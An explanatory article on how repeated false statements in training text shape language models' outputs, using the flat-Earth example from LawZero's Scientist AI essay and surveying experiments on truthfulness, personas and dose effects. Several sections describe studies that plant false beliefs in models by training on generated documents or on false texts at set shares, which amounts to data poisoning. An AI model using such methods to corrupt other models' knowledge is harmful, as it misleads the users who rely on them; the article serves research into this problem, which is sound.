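# Learning who says a falsehood without adopting it: repeated false claims in training text and the flat-Earth example

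## The flat-Earth example and the claims it makes

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text from a very large collection of existing text, much of it from the internet. The collection contains false statements and may repeat the same one many times. The flat-Earth example is a thought experiment about what such repetition does to a model and whether developers could prevent the damage by recording who made each statement. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) use it in *The Scientist AI* to explain one part of their design for a new kind of AI system.

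The essay, subtitled *Safe by Design, by Not Desiring*, is dated March 12, 2026. Damiano Fornasiere and Oliver Richardson, who contributed equally, wrote it with Gaël Gendron, Iulian Serban and Yoshua Bengio at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montréal. Bengio, a Turing Award winner, launched LawZero in June 2025 to develop AI systems that are safe by design.

The example is an internet flooded with text saying "the Earth is flat." According to the paper, ordinary training on that text leads to models that claim the Earth is flat, unless a later stage of training repairs them. Each further occurrence of the sentence makes "the problem more severe and the fix more difficult." According to the paper, a dataset that attributes every statement to its source has "no such issue," because each declaration that the Earth is flat only improves the model's understanding of the people who say so, without necessarily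 making the model more likely to adopt the belief.

The flat-Earth example comes from a section called "Truth and Context," which describes two problems with learning from human text. The first is that people write with purposes, such as persuading or entertaining, so a model trained on their writing learns patterns of goal-seeking along with facts. The second, which the flat-Earth example illustrates, is that people also write things that are untrue, and a model that treats assertions as ground truth learns to reproduce them with confidence. The proposed remedy, called contextualization, is to rewrite training text to record that a particular source made a claim at a particular time, which is true even if the claim is false. For example, it is true that Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth, even though he was wrong.

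*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) set out a research plan for the Scientist AI, a system that would estimate how probable statements about the world are and have no goals of its own. People could use it in research and as a safety check on other AI systems. Its designers want to separate what people say from what is true so that the system can learn from human text without taking in human goals and biases as facts, as LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains.

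### Where the flood enters and where the fix comes

The example relies on training having two stages. Developers begin with a corpus, the text the model will learn from. For leading models, the corpus holds an immense number of examples from across the internet, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026). During pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model processes this corpus and an algorithm adjusts its internal settings to make it better at predicting the next piece of text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text a person gives it.

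Post-training follows pretraining and shapes how the model answers. Developers may train the base model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, or collect human judgments of its answers and reward it for the kind people prefer. The public mostly uses models that have been through both stages.

In the flat-Earth example, the repeated false claims are in the pretraining corpus and the fix comes in post-training. So the statement that training "leads to models that claim the Earth to be flat" is about a model after pretraining but before any attempt to correct it. The example also depends on the false claims reaching the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers filter their corpora and remove duplicate data. This would reduce the number of identical pages, but would have less effect on different pages that all make the same claim.

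### Five claims

The whole passage takes up four sentences in the essay, and they contain at least five separate claims about what training does:

1. If the corpus contains enough text saying that the Earth is flat, the model will say so too.
2. Each additional instance of the sentence, meaning each occurrence in the pretraining corpus, makes the problem worse.
3. Each additional instance also makes the problem harder to fix in post-training.
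4. A dataset that attributes every statement to its source does not cause the problem.
5. In such a dataset, additional instances improve the model's knowledge of the people who make the claim.

Most of these claims could be true even if the adjacent ones were false. A model might adopt the falsehood once flat-Earth pages make up a certain share of what it reads about the planet's shape, and get no worse as the share rises further. Flooding would then do the harm described, but the millionth instance would add nothing to it. Or the model might state the falsehood more and more firmly as instances accumulate, and still give it up after the same small amount of corrective training.

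Either of the two claims about attributed data could likewise be true without the other. A model could learn nothing from attributed statements, and so stay right about the Earth but ignorant about flat-Earthers. It could also learn in great detail who holds the view, where they publish and how they argue, and start saying that the Earth is flat. The second outcome is the one that would hurt the proposal, because better knowledge of the claimants would then not show that the model had avoided adopting the claim.

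The passage reports and cites no experiments, so all five claims need support from elsewhere. This is reasonable for an illustration in an essay that its authors call non-technical, and they say at the end that they are testing each component at increasing scales. The claims about attributed data also concern contextualization, which LawZero had not yet fully specified. Four months after the essay, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) still described it only by the requirements it must meet, without a completed algorithm.

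One of the two hedges in the wording, "absent a post-training fix", leaves open that a fix may exist. Developers routinely post-train the models they release, so the claim that a flooded model asserts the falsehood, taken by itself, describes few of the systems people use. The claim that each instance makes the repair harder therefore matters more, because repetition in the corpus could still affect users if the repair is incomplete or too expensive.

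The other hedge is "without necessarily affecting." Strictly, it means only that a model can learn from attributed flat-Earth text without becoming more inclined to agree with it, not that this will always happen. The words just before it are much stronger: the attributed dataset has "no such issue," and each declaration serves "only" to teach the model about the speakers. The weaker version fits better with the rest of the essay. Fornasiere and colleagues want the model to infer whether a statement is true from patterns of evidence, and what people say is evidence. If many independent and reliable sources report that a bridge has collapsed, a sensible reader should believe it. A method that stopped testimony from ever changing the model's estimate would keep it from adopting flat-Earthers' claims, but it would also stop the model from learning most of what it could learn by reading.

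Other words in the passage have no hedge. "Flooded" has no number attached, so it is unclear whether the false pages outnumber the true ones or merely become common. "Each instance" includes every occurrence, from the first to the billionth.

### Reporting, asserting and relying

Fornasiere and colleagues write of models that "claim" the Earth is flat. In a May 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that even if a lot of people said the Earth is flat, this would not make the Scientist AI "believe" it. Claiming and believing are different, and a model can do one without the other.

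A model asserts a claim when it states the claim as true in its own answer. It reports a claim when it says that somebody else holds it. And it relies on a claim when it uses the claim to work out something else, often without mentioning it. One imaginary model could give all three of these answers:

| Question | Answer | Treatment of the flat-Earth claim |
|---|---|---|
| What do flat-Earthers say? | "They say that the Earth is flat and that it is constantly accelerating upward." | The model reports it |
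| What shape is the Earth? | "The Earth is round." | The model does not assert it |
| How far can a ship sail west? | "Until it reaches the edge." | The model relies on it |

The answer about flat-Earthers is correct whatever shape the Earth has, and an astronomer could give it. (The upward acceleration comes from the Flat Earth Society's FAQ, which Bengio and colleagues use as their later version of the example.) If the model had answered "flat" when asked about the planet's shape, it would have asserted the claim. Neither the question about the ship nor its answer mentions the Earth's shape, but the answer makes sense only if the Earth has an edge.

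The ship question is a rough test, though. One popular flat-Earth map shows the planet as a disc with the North Pole at its center, so sailing west means circling the Pole. If no land gets in the way, a ship can do that forever on either the disc or a globe. A sharper test would be to ask the model for the length of that circle at 40 degrees south. It is about 31,000 kilometers on a globe, but about 91,000 on the disc if distances from the Pole match the real ones. The model's answer would show which shape its calculation assumed, even if its previous answer was that the Earth is round.

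Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) built tests of this kind in *Believe It or Not*. To plant a false claim in a language model, they trained it on thousands of generated documents that treated the claim as true. One such claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. Besides asking the model about baking temperatures, they had it write code for a smart oven, asked about temperature-related safety protocols in commercial bakeries, and asked for a rough estimate of a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last and therefore on how hot they run. They reasoned that a model that truly believed a claim would apply it in such tasks as well as repeat it.

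The researchers also found a case where two tests gave conflicting answers, much as in the table. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law (the true law is an inverse square) used the false law to solve physics problems. But when they showed it a text containing the same law and asked what was wrong, it could identify the law as false, so whether the model "believed" the law depends on which test is used.

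For this reason, it is safest to use "belief" only together with a measure. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, use a working definition in which a model believes a fact when it behaves as if it does. Slocum and colleagues also require the model to use the claim in related tasks, keep to it under challenge, and show internal activity that resembles what true statements produce. Neither definition requires a view about whether a model has a mind. Under both, a model can pass on one measure and fail on another, so a statement that a large volume of text changed a model's beliefs is hard to interpret without knowing whether the researchers looked at the answer the model prefers or at its use of that answer elsewhere.

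Tests also need to distinguish reporting a false claim from asserting it. Sutradhar and Roger put a false fact in a model's instructions, and a second language model judged whether each answer followed the fact and whether it named the instructions as the source. They wanted the model to present the fact as its own knowledge, so an answer like "the provided facts say" counted as a failure. Before any special training, when the small model they studied followed the false fact, it almost always attributed it to the instructions. A score that counted only agreement with the fact would not have distinguished these attributed answers from assertions.

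If a base model trained on text flooded with flat-Earth claims continues "The Earth is" with "flat," it asserts the claim by the definition above, because it states the claim without attributing it to anyone. But the output is also a prediction of how a page from the corpus would continue. Bengio made a similar point in the 80,000 Hours interview when he said that questions to an ordinary language model bring out what a person would say. On that view, the sentence describes the corpus, though a reader can't tell this from the sentence alone.

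This affects what would count as evidence for the five claims. A direct question about the planet's shape can show whether a flooded model asserts the falsehood. "More severe" is vaguer, because with more instances a model might give the false answer more often, give it to a wider range of questions, or start using it in calculations. An experiment that measures one of these may miss the others. Post-training could correct the model's answers about the Earth's shape but leave its sailing distances wrong, so a test of the repair has to cover both. To support the claim about attributed data, a test would have to show that the model describes flat-Earthers more accurately as the instances increase, while its answers about the planet's shape and its sailing distances stay as good as they would have been without the flood.

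## Why a next-word predictor repeats what it reads often

During pretraining, a language model predicts the next word by assigning a probability to every word in its vocabulary. The probability of word w is p(w | c), where c is the context, or the text that comes before. (Real models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but whole words are easier to follow.) The training algorithm then computes a penalty of −ln p(w | c) for the word w that actually came next. The penalty is close to zero if the model gave that word a probability close to 1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The average penalty over the corpus is the cross-entropy loss, and pretraining adjusts the model to lower it.

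Suppose that one context occurs many times in the corpus, with different words after it. Let q(w) be the fraction of those occurrences in which the word w follows. The average loss on that context is

L = −Σ q(w) ln p(w | c)

and it is lowest when p(w | c) equals q(w) for every word. The proof is short if there are only two possible continuations. If the false one follows with frequency q and the model gives it probability p, then L = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). The slope of L with respect to p is (1 − q)/(1 − p) − q/p, which is negative when p is below q, positive when p is above q, and zero when they are equal. The best predictor for this context therefore reproduces the frequencies in its data, and the formula contains no term for whether a continuation is true.

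### Counting up to "flat"

In a hypothetical corpus, 1,000 texts contain the words "The Earth is" followed by a shape. The next word is "round" in 980 of them and "flat" in 20. Someone then adds 1,000 more "flat" texts, and later another 8,000. The table shows what the best predictor predicts at each stage.

| "Round" texts | "Flat" texts | p(flat) | Log-odds of "flat" | Rise in p(flat) from one more "flat" text |
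|---|---|---|---|---|
| 980 | 20 | 0.02 | −3.9 | 0.00098 |
| 980 | 1,020 | 0.51 | 0.0 | 0.00024 |
| 980 | 9,020 | 0.90 | 2.2 | 0.00001 |

Each additional "flat" text raises the probability of "flat," as the flat-Earth passage claims, but by less than the one before. The first 1,000 added texts raise it by 0.49, and the next 8,000 by only 0.39. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "flat" to the probability of "round," so they are zero when the two are equally likely. They have no upper limit, but they also rise more and more slowly, because each doubling of the number of "flat" texts adds about 0.7, whether it takes 20 new texts or 9,020.

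Once the training text contains 9,020 "flat" texts and 980 "round" ones, a predictor that matches these frequencies has an average loss of 0.32 on this context. A predictor that kept the right answer, still giving "flat" a probability of 0.02, would have a loss of 3.53, so further training would move it toward the false answer.

The effect on the model's output depends on how its developer has the program choose words from the probabilities. If the program draws each word at random according to its probability, a model that gives "flat" a probability of 0.51 outputs it about half the time. If the program always takes the most probable word, the model outputs "round" until the "flat" texts outnumber the 980 "round" ones, and "flat" after that. The 961st added text would flip the answer, although it barely changes the probability. An experiment that records only the top answer may therefore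 show a sudden change when the probabilities changed gradually.

### Copying common errors

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) defines an imitative falsehood as a false answer that has a high likelihood in the text the model learned from. The paper contrasts this with an ordinary mistake, such as when OpenAI's GPT-3 was asked for 1241 × 123 and answered 14812 (the product is 152,643). GPT-3 made that mistake because it hadn't learned multiplication well enough, not because it had read the wrong answer. A larger model fits its training data more closely, so it should be better at multiplication but worse on questions where the training text contains a popular error.

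TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Its 817 questions cover subjects from health and law to conspiracy theories, and some people answer them wrongly because of a misconception. The best model answered 58% truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Within a family of models, the largest was generally the least truthful. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck, while the smallest answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light.

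Part of this gap comes from the scoring, which counts "No comment" and true but irrelevant remarks as truthful, so a small model could do well by saying little of use. But larger models also did worse when they had to choose between given answers. When Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones, so the form of the questions had not caused their lower scores. Paraphrasing the original questions hardly changed the scores.

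The 58% figure tells us little about how models answer ordinary questions, because the researchers selected 437 of the 817 questions by discarding those that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly. They also did not count how often each misconception appears in the training text, so the claim that the models were copying frequent errors is an inference from the pattern of results, though a good one.

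The trend with size has not lasted. In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) found that later models' scores seemed to improve with scale, even for base models. Chat models did substantially better than base models of similar general ability, which Evans and colleagues took as a sign that post-training makes models more truthful. On a new version of the test with two answers per question, they judged that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model they tried, was probably close to a human baseline and that the other models were lower.

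Current scores on the benchmark are hard to interpret, though. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions, which led Evans and colleagues to make a new version with two answers per question. Answer style also gives away some of the true answers in the new version. *judging by the cover*, a page on the University of Utah's computer science site, describes a classifier that never sees the question and uses six features of an answer's style to pick out true answers with 68.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of its success comes from negation. On a public leaderboard in September 2026, 16 of the 18 models scored below 68.9%, although the leaderboard measures how models answer the questions, which is a different task. The questions have also been public since 2021,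 so newer corpora may contain them along with the right answers.

Even with these doubts, the change in base models is hard to explain with a theory based on counting alone. If models only got better at matching frequencies as they grew, the newer ones should repeat popular errors more reliably than GPT-3 did.

### What the simple count leaves out

The calculation with 1,000 texts treated "The Earth is" as the whole context. A real model conditions on everything before those words, including the page's title, style and other claims. Suppose that 500 of the "round" texts are encyclopedia entries, and that the remaining 480 and all 9,020 "flat" texts are forum posts. Over the whole corpus, "flat" still follows 90% of the time. But the best predictor gives it a probability of 0.95 in a forum post and zero in an encyclopedia entry. Adding forum posts doesn't change the prediction for encyclopedia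 entries.

A user's question usually reads like neither an encyclopedia article nor a forum post, so the model's prediction is a weighted mix of the two. Suppose the wording makes an encyclopedia-like continuation 30% likely and a forum-like one 70% likely, and "flat" has a probability of 0 in the first and 0.95 in the second. The overall probability of "flat" is then 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665. A more formal question might change the weights enough to change the answer. Repeated false claims can therefore change what the model predicts within each kind of text, and they can also make one kind so common that the model gives it a high weight by default.

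Models also generalize across wordings. Most long contexts occur only once in a corpus, so the model has no frequency to match and must use what it learned from similar passages. "Our planet is a disc" and "NASA invented the globe" should both make "flat" more likely after "The Earth is," even though neither contains that phrase. The paraphrase test by Lin and colleagues is consistent with this, since the misconceptions persisted after rewording.

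The same process can also favor true claims. Pages about time zones, eclipses, flight routes and satellites may never mention the Earth's shape, but the numbers in them are much easier to predict for a globe than for a disc. A model could therefore lower its loss on those pages by representing the Earth as round. This does not guarantee that it would say the Earth is round when asked directly. A large enough model could use a globe to predict flight times and still complete "The Earth is" with "flat," because each answer minimizes the loss on its own kind of text.

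Wording can also change whether a text makes the claim at all. In *On Fact and Frequency*, van de Sande, Acar and colleagues (2025) took false statements about the climate that three language models had correctly labeled false and reworded them to sound uncertain. The models stopped labeling them false in about 25% of cases, and in about half when the new wording was of the type "It is believed that ..." Some of these changes are correct, because a statement like "Some people believe the earth is flat" is true, as the researchers note. They also asked each model to rate, from 1 to 100, how often people make statements of that type. The higher a model's estimate, the less likely it was to label the statement false. Each extra point raised the odds of a label other than "false" by about 7% for GPT-4o and by less for the other two models. This is only weak evidence that frequency matters, because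 the estimates came from the models and not from counts of their training text.

Frequency alone can explain some of the true answers that models give, because wrong answers to a question tend to vary more than right ones. If half of the texts say that a bridge opened in 1932 and the other half are spread evenly over ten wrong years, a model that copies frequencies gives 1932 a probability of 0.5 and each wrong year 0.05, even without any bias toward truth. A large number of flat-Earth texts removes this advantage because they all give the same wrong answer. Researchers have proposed several other reasons why a model might favor the truth, and the flat-Earth case tests each of them in a different way.

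### Reliable and unreliable personas

In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) started from the idea that text comes from many agents with different beliefs and styles, such as the BBC or a conspiracy site. They proposed that agents who are usually right share features, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts, and they called a cluster of such agents a persona. A model that infers which persona a text belongs to can predict the text better. It can also continue the text truthfully on a topic it has never seen that agent write about.

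Researchers tested whether a model infers a persona from the question, using TruthfulQA questions and Alpaca, a model with instruction tuning. If it does, its internal activity should contain a trace of the persona before the answer begins. A simple classifier given that activity at the end of the question predicted whether the coming answer would be truthful, with a better-than-chance score of about 65% on F1, a standard measure. The researchers then finetuned the model (trained it further) on true answers to 80% of the questions. On the remaining questions, which concerned unrelated facts, the share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%, according to an automatic judge. Finetuning on false answers lowered it to 10%. Finetuning on the same number of general trivia questions gave no improvement, so practice at answering questions was not enough.

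The finetuning result is weaker than it looks. Joshi and colleagues point out that "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, and the Utah classifier shows how much negation alone can achieve, so the model may have learned partly to contradict the question. On a separate set of 83 misconceptions, truthfulness as rated by human judges rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Training on false answers still caused a clear drop, to 31%.

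In their other experiment, they controlled the training text completely by training small models from scratch on equations, each labeled with the name of an invented agent. Every operator had a true and a false meaning, such as addition and subtraction. In one version of the data, two agents nearly always used the true meanings and a third nearly always used the false ones. When a new agent used the true meanings of three operators, the model predicted that the agent would also use the true meaning of the fourth. In the other version, no agent was reliable on every operator, and each was right about a different pair. A model trained on this version predicted the false meaning for the same new agent. Both versions contained every true answer, but in the second nothing linked the true answers together.

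The researchers could read both the true and the false answer to an equation from inside the model that had learned the reliable cluster, whichever agent the equation belonged to. They suggest that the model computes both answers and then picks one. If large models do the same, training on many repeated flat-Earth claims might change only which answer they give and leave intact their knowledge that the Earth is round.

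According to this account, the effect of the flood depends on who appears to have written it. If the pages resemble other unreliable text, adding more would make the model better at predicting unreliable text, but it would still answer a textbook-style question correctly. The number of pages would matter mainly when a question gives no clue to the kind of source, because the most common kind then has the most weight. But if newspapers, textbooks and encyclopedias also said that the Earth is flat, the model would give the false answer even in its reliable persona.

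### True statements that occur together

A model could learn to distinguish true statements from false ones even if reliable sources don't share a style, as long as their true statements tend to appear near one another. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows why this would be enough. For example, if a text calls the moon landing a hoax, a model that represents this claim as false can raise the probability that the text will later call the Earth flat.

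They built an artificial language in which each text contains two facts, such as the capital of France and the nationality of Churchill. With probability ρ both facts are correct, and otherwise both are random. After reading the first fact, a model that knows whether it was correct can predict the second better. If there are many possible answers, the saving in loss on the second fact is

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

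which is the entropy of the hidden true-or-false variable, measured in bits. It reaches its maximum of one bit when half of the texts are true. When 99% are true it is only 0.08 bits, but even this was enough. A small model memorized the correct facts within about 1,000 training batches and at first predicted them everywhere, including in the false texts. After about 7,500 batches it abruptly began to separate true from false texts internally, and its confidence in the memorized answer fell when the text had started with a falsehood.

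Llama-3-8B, a language model that Meta trained on ordinary text, behaved similarly. The researchers had it complete sentences about which language a person speaks. After two false sentences of the same kind, it assigned the right answer a probability about 4.5 times lower than after two true ones. They then found the direction in the model's internal activity that separated true sentences from false ones. Shifting the activity toward the true side tended to raise the probability of the right answer, even after false sentences.

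There are two reasons for caution. First, the experiments depend on false statements clustering in real text, and the evidence for this comes from a collection of news articles in which annotators labeled every event. Two events from the same article were both labeled "certainly false" about twice as often as chance would predict. But these labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that a minister did not resign would count as "false." The clustering of denied events is therefore not good evidence that errors cluster. Second, a direction that separates true from false sentences in one dataset may not work in others. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) examined 16 open models and found that common methods for locating such a direction were unreliable and transferred poorly, and that the models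 did not encode falsehood as the simple opposite of truth.

Ravfogel and colleagues define the true answer for a given subject as the one that appears most often in the training data. The model compares what it reads with what it has memorized, and it has memorized the majority answer. When flat-Earth texts are a minority, this favors the truth, because the model can learn to group them with other statements that contradict its memory. If they become the large majority, "flat" is the memorized answer and a text that says "round" looks false. The model would then be less confident about the other claims in accurate geography pages. A separate problem would arise if flat-Earth pages were correct about everything else, because their other statements would give no sign of the false one.

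### Truth as the shorter description

The last account starts from the fact that a good predictor can serve as a file compressor. A word with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store, so lowering the cross-entropy loss means storing the corpus in fewer bits. Correct arithmetic takes few bits because a few rules generate all the answers, while random mistakes take many because each one needs its own entry. A model under pressure to compress might therefore come to favor truths over errors, but the same reasoning suggests that it would not favor them over a false system with equally simple rules.

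*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested this by training small models on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In some corpora the errors were random. In others they all followed one false rule, such as expanding a(b + c) as ab + c. To avoid the scattering effect in the bridge example, the main measure compares the probability of the correct answer with the total probability of all the wrong answers the error generator could produce. A model that only copied frequencies would give the correct answer exactly 50% of the combined probability.

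The correct answer got 59% against random errors in a model with 86 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. It would have got 78% if compared with only the single error in the corpus, so most of that apparent preference for truth came from scattering. Against the consistent false rule, the correct answer got 49%, which is no preference. Results were similar in models of up to 3 billion parameters, with 54% to 57% against random errors and 49% to 51% against the false rule. These models followed the majority when the proportions changed. When 80% of the solutions used the false rule, a small model gave the false solution a higher probability in 90% of cases.

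The evidence for the compression explanation is weaker than the evidence for the contrast it predicted. If models favor whatever is shorter to describe, a false rule that needs more stored numbers should lose more often. Krestnikov varied the number from 1 to 64, but the correct answer's share in the 86-million-parameter model went from 56% to 51% instead of rising. Whether the model could predict which error would appear mattered more than the length of the rule. Krestnikov had claimed in an earlier version of the work that compression was the mechanism, but withdrew that claim in the revision and kept compression only as an interpretation. The 56% is also an exception to the main finding, because it is a small preference for the truth over a single consistent false rule, and Krestnikov has no explanation for it.

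These are small models trained on mathematics, so the percentages don't carry over to a web-scale corpus. But the finding about consistent errors applies directly to a large number of flat-Earth texts, because they all repeat the same answer, "flat". On the planet's shape alone, nothing in these results suggests that a model would avoid learning that answer, and it would give whichever answer was more common in its training text.

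It is less clear whether the rest of the corpus would help. Flat-Earth claims conflict with much other text, while a false rule for expanding brackets conflicted only with the correct solutions beside it. In another test, Krestnikov added tasks whose answers depended on the falsified ones, so that an error led to a contradiction elsewhere. The small models then ranked the correct solution above the false one in 60–71% of cases, up from 47–51%. This fits the idea that true statements support each other, but the result relies on the pairwise comparison that had exaggerated the effect of random errors, and nobody has repeated the test with the better measure.

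Flat-Earth texts agree on the Earth's shape but disagree on much else, and may give different maps, distances and reasons why the Sun sets. Their agreement on "flat" would act like the single false rule, and their disagreements like random errors. If this analogy holds, a model trained on a flood of these texts could state that the Earth is flat and still give roughly correct sailing distances, because the accurate figures would be the only ones that many texts share. That would no longer be true in a more disciplined campaign, where every page calculated its distances from the same map and so repeated the same false figures.

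## How much repetition it takes

In the frequency calculation, each additional "flat" text makes "flat" more probable, but by less than the one before. The calculation assumes an ideal predictor that has fully learned its corpus. Researchers study real models by varying the amount of false text and comparing the results.

A dose can mean the number of instances or the false share, the fraction of texts about a question that give the false answer. If a corpus doubles with the same mix, the number doubles but the share doesn't change. The flat-Earth passage is about the number, since it claims that each instance makes the problem worse. In the frequency calculation, though, an extra instance matters only because it raises the share.

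### Raising the false share

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) took four finished Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and gave each one further next-word training, called continual pretraining, on texts that answered factual questions either correctly or falsely. For example, some texts said that hockey players hit a puck, and others that they hit a rubber ball. GPT-5 proposed the false answers and the researchers checked them. The texts imitated news stories, forum posts, encyclopedia entries, social media captions and academic prose.

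The full collection had 147,884 texts about 212 items, or about 700 per item. To save computing time, the researchers trained on a subset of 52 items. They set the false share at 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1.0 and trained for about 12,000 steps of about 1,000 tokens each.

They defined a model's belief as its preference between the two answers:

ΔLL = log p(true answer | question) − log p(false answer | question)

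A positive value means the model prefers the true answer. The measure compares only two answers, so a model can prefer the true one and still write something else. The researchers therefore also had the models write answers, which they sorted into correct, false and ambiguous (matching neither option).

At a false share of 0.1, the models gave the false answer in 5–9% of cases. This rose to 27–33% at 0.5 and to over 55% at 0.9 and 1.0, with a peak of about 64% in the largest model. The abstract gives "over 55%" for all false shares from 0.5 up, but the detailed results don't support this at 0.5. About 25–35% of answers were ambiguous throughout, so the false text mostly replaced true answers with false ones and did not make the models vaguer.

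If we leave out the ambiguous answers, the share of false answers is fairly close to the share in the training text. With a false share of 0.1, the 3-billion-parameter model gave 8% false answers and 64% true ones, so 11% of its clear answers were false. At 0.5, between 36% and 51% of clear answers were false, depending on the model. Even at 1.0, when the new corpus never contained the true answer, the models didn't always give the false one, presumably because they had learned the true answer in their original pretraining.

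These percentages can't separate the effect of the share of false texts from the effect of their number, because the training runs were all about equally long, so a higher share also meant more false texts. But Churina and colleagues also measured the 3-billion-parameter model's preference at several points during training, which allows a rough comparison. Multiplying the number of training steps at each point by the false share shows how much false text the model had been trained on by then. The last column gives the average log-odds of the true answer against the false one, based on the first token of each. Negative numbers mean a preference for the false answer.

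| False share | Training steps so far | Steps' worth of false text | Log-odds of the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1,161 | 1,161 | −4.8 |
| 0.1 | 11,310 | 1,131 | +3 to +4 |
| 0.5 | 11,650 | 5,825 | −1.5 |
| 0.9 | 11,800 | 10,620 | −4.5 |
| 1.0 | 11,610 | 11,610 | −7.3 |

In the first two rows, the model had read almost the same amount of false text. It strongly preferred the false answer when it had read nothing else, and the true answer when it had also read nine times as much true text. At a false share of 0.5, it had read five times as much false text as in the first row, but its preference for the false answer was weaker. The comparison is imperfect because training makes smaller adjustments late in a run, so later texts have less effect. But this applies to true and false texts alike, so it is unlikely to explain why the preference reversed. The number of false instances is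 therefore a poor guide to the damage when the training text also contradicts the claim, unless we know how much true text there is.

The researchers also used activation patching to test whether they could recover the true answer from inside the altered models. They ran an unaltered version of the model on the same question, copied its internal activity at one layer into the altered model, and let the altered model finish the computation. This restored the preference for the true answer in up to 56.8% of cases. It worked less well when the altered model preferred the false answer more strongly. Layers near the end of the network mattered most. When the researchers asked which animal runs fastest, the altered model's activity favored "cheetah" over the false answer "tiger" for roughly the first 26 of 36 layers, and then reversed. On other questions the reversal came much earlier.

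The change went beyond the exact wording of the training texts. The models also gave fewer correct answers when asked in Russian, although they gave ambiguous answers more often than the false one. Early in training, a model asked to justify a false answer could produce a fluent explanation, for example that helium's atomic number is 4 because it has four protons (it has two). After more training, the explanations broke down into repeated phrases, but the false answers remained.

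The corpus consisted entirely of texts about the 52 items, so a model read about them repeatedly with nothing else in between. Flat-Earth pages are a tiny part of a web corpus, and would be even if they outnumbered accurate pages about the planet's shape. The experiment also trained finished models further instead of training new ones from scratch, and the largest had 7 billion parameters. It tested only four shares of false text, so it can't show where between 0.1 and 0.5 the damage begins to grow quickly.

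Krestnikov fills one of these gaps by training small models on mathematics from scratch, so they had no earlier knowledge to overwrite. When correct solutions and solutions using a consistent false rule were equally common, the models showed no clear preference. But when only 60% of the solutions used the false rule, the model ranked the false solution above the correct one in 72% of pairs. Random errors did less harm, even when they far outnumbered correct solutions. With four random errors for every correct solution, a model that only matched frequencies would give the correct solution 20% of the combined probability, but an 86-million-parameter model gave it 36%.

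### Repetition in people and in models

Psychologists have found that repeated exposure to a false statement makes it seem more true to people, even when they know the right answer. This is called the illusory truth effect. Churina and colleagues took many of their questions from a general-knowledge collection, following earlier research on the effect. They use the effect as an analogy and say that researchers must test whether models show something similar.

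The analogy holds in one respect, since their models also had the right answer before the repetition began. But people who rate a statement as more true because they have heard it before are making an error of judgment. A next-word predictor gives a repeated sentence a higher probability because training rewards it for doing so, which needn't involve any judgment about truth.

Van de Sande and colleagues asked models separately whether the reworded climate claims were true and how often people make claims like them. The models were less likely to call a claim false if they estimated that people often make such claims.

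Even so, the frequency estimates predicted the labels poorly. On a measure of fit where 1 is perfect, they scored about 0.2 for GPT-4o and below 0.04 for the other two models. Wording could also explain part of the link, since putting "It is believed that" in front of a claim may make it sound more common and also make it harder to call false. The researchers compare their result to the illusory truth effect, but they didn't repeat any statement to a model, so the result doesn't show how a given amount of repetition changes a model's answers.

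### Sudden flips and gradual shifts

Churina and colleagues found that the models' preferences stayed stable for long stretches of training and then quickly switched to the false answer. With a false share of 1.0, the shift was visible after about 1,000 steps. That is about a million tokens based on the batch size in their appendix, although their main text gives about 100,000. They suggest that the false association builds up unseen until it reaches a critical level and then takes over.

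If this is right, most instances have no visible effect and a few have a large one. But a model's preferred answer can also flip suddenly even if its probabilities change gradually, as in the frequency calculation.

At a false share of 1.0, the 3-billion-parameter model's log-odds of the true answer fell from about +0.5 at step 100 to −4.8 at step 1,161, then by only another 2.5 over roughly the next 10,000 steps. In the frequency calculation, ten times as many false texts would lower the log-odds by 2.3, so the later part of the run fits the idea of diminishing returns. The smaller adjustments late in training may also have contributed to the slowdown, and three measurements are too few to rule out a jump between them.

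Tian and Rizoiu (2026) give a clearer example of how a gradual change can look sudden in *Misinformation Without Triggers*. They trained models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin" and compared them with copies trained on the same number of true statements. After 500 false statements per fact, two small Qwen2.5 models each still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. After 1,000, both always preferred the false one, and six other models did so at least 95.8% of the time.

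A simple right-or-wrong test made 500 statements seem to have worked on about half of the facts and failed on the rest, but the smaller of the two models had shifted by similar amounts on both groups. On the facts where it still favored the true capital, the margin had dropped from 18.4 to 0.15 natural-log units per token. On the others, it had gone from 16.4 in favor of the true capital to 0.30 in favor of the false one. The first group had moved slightly further, but still favored the true capital because it had started with a larger margin.

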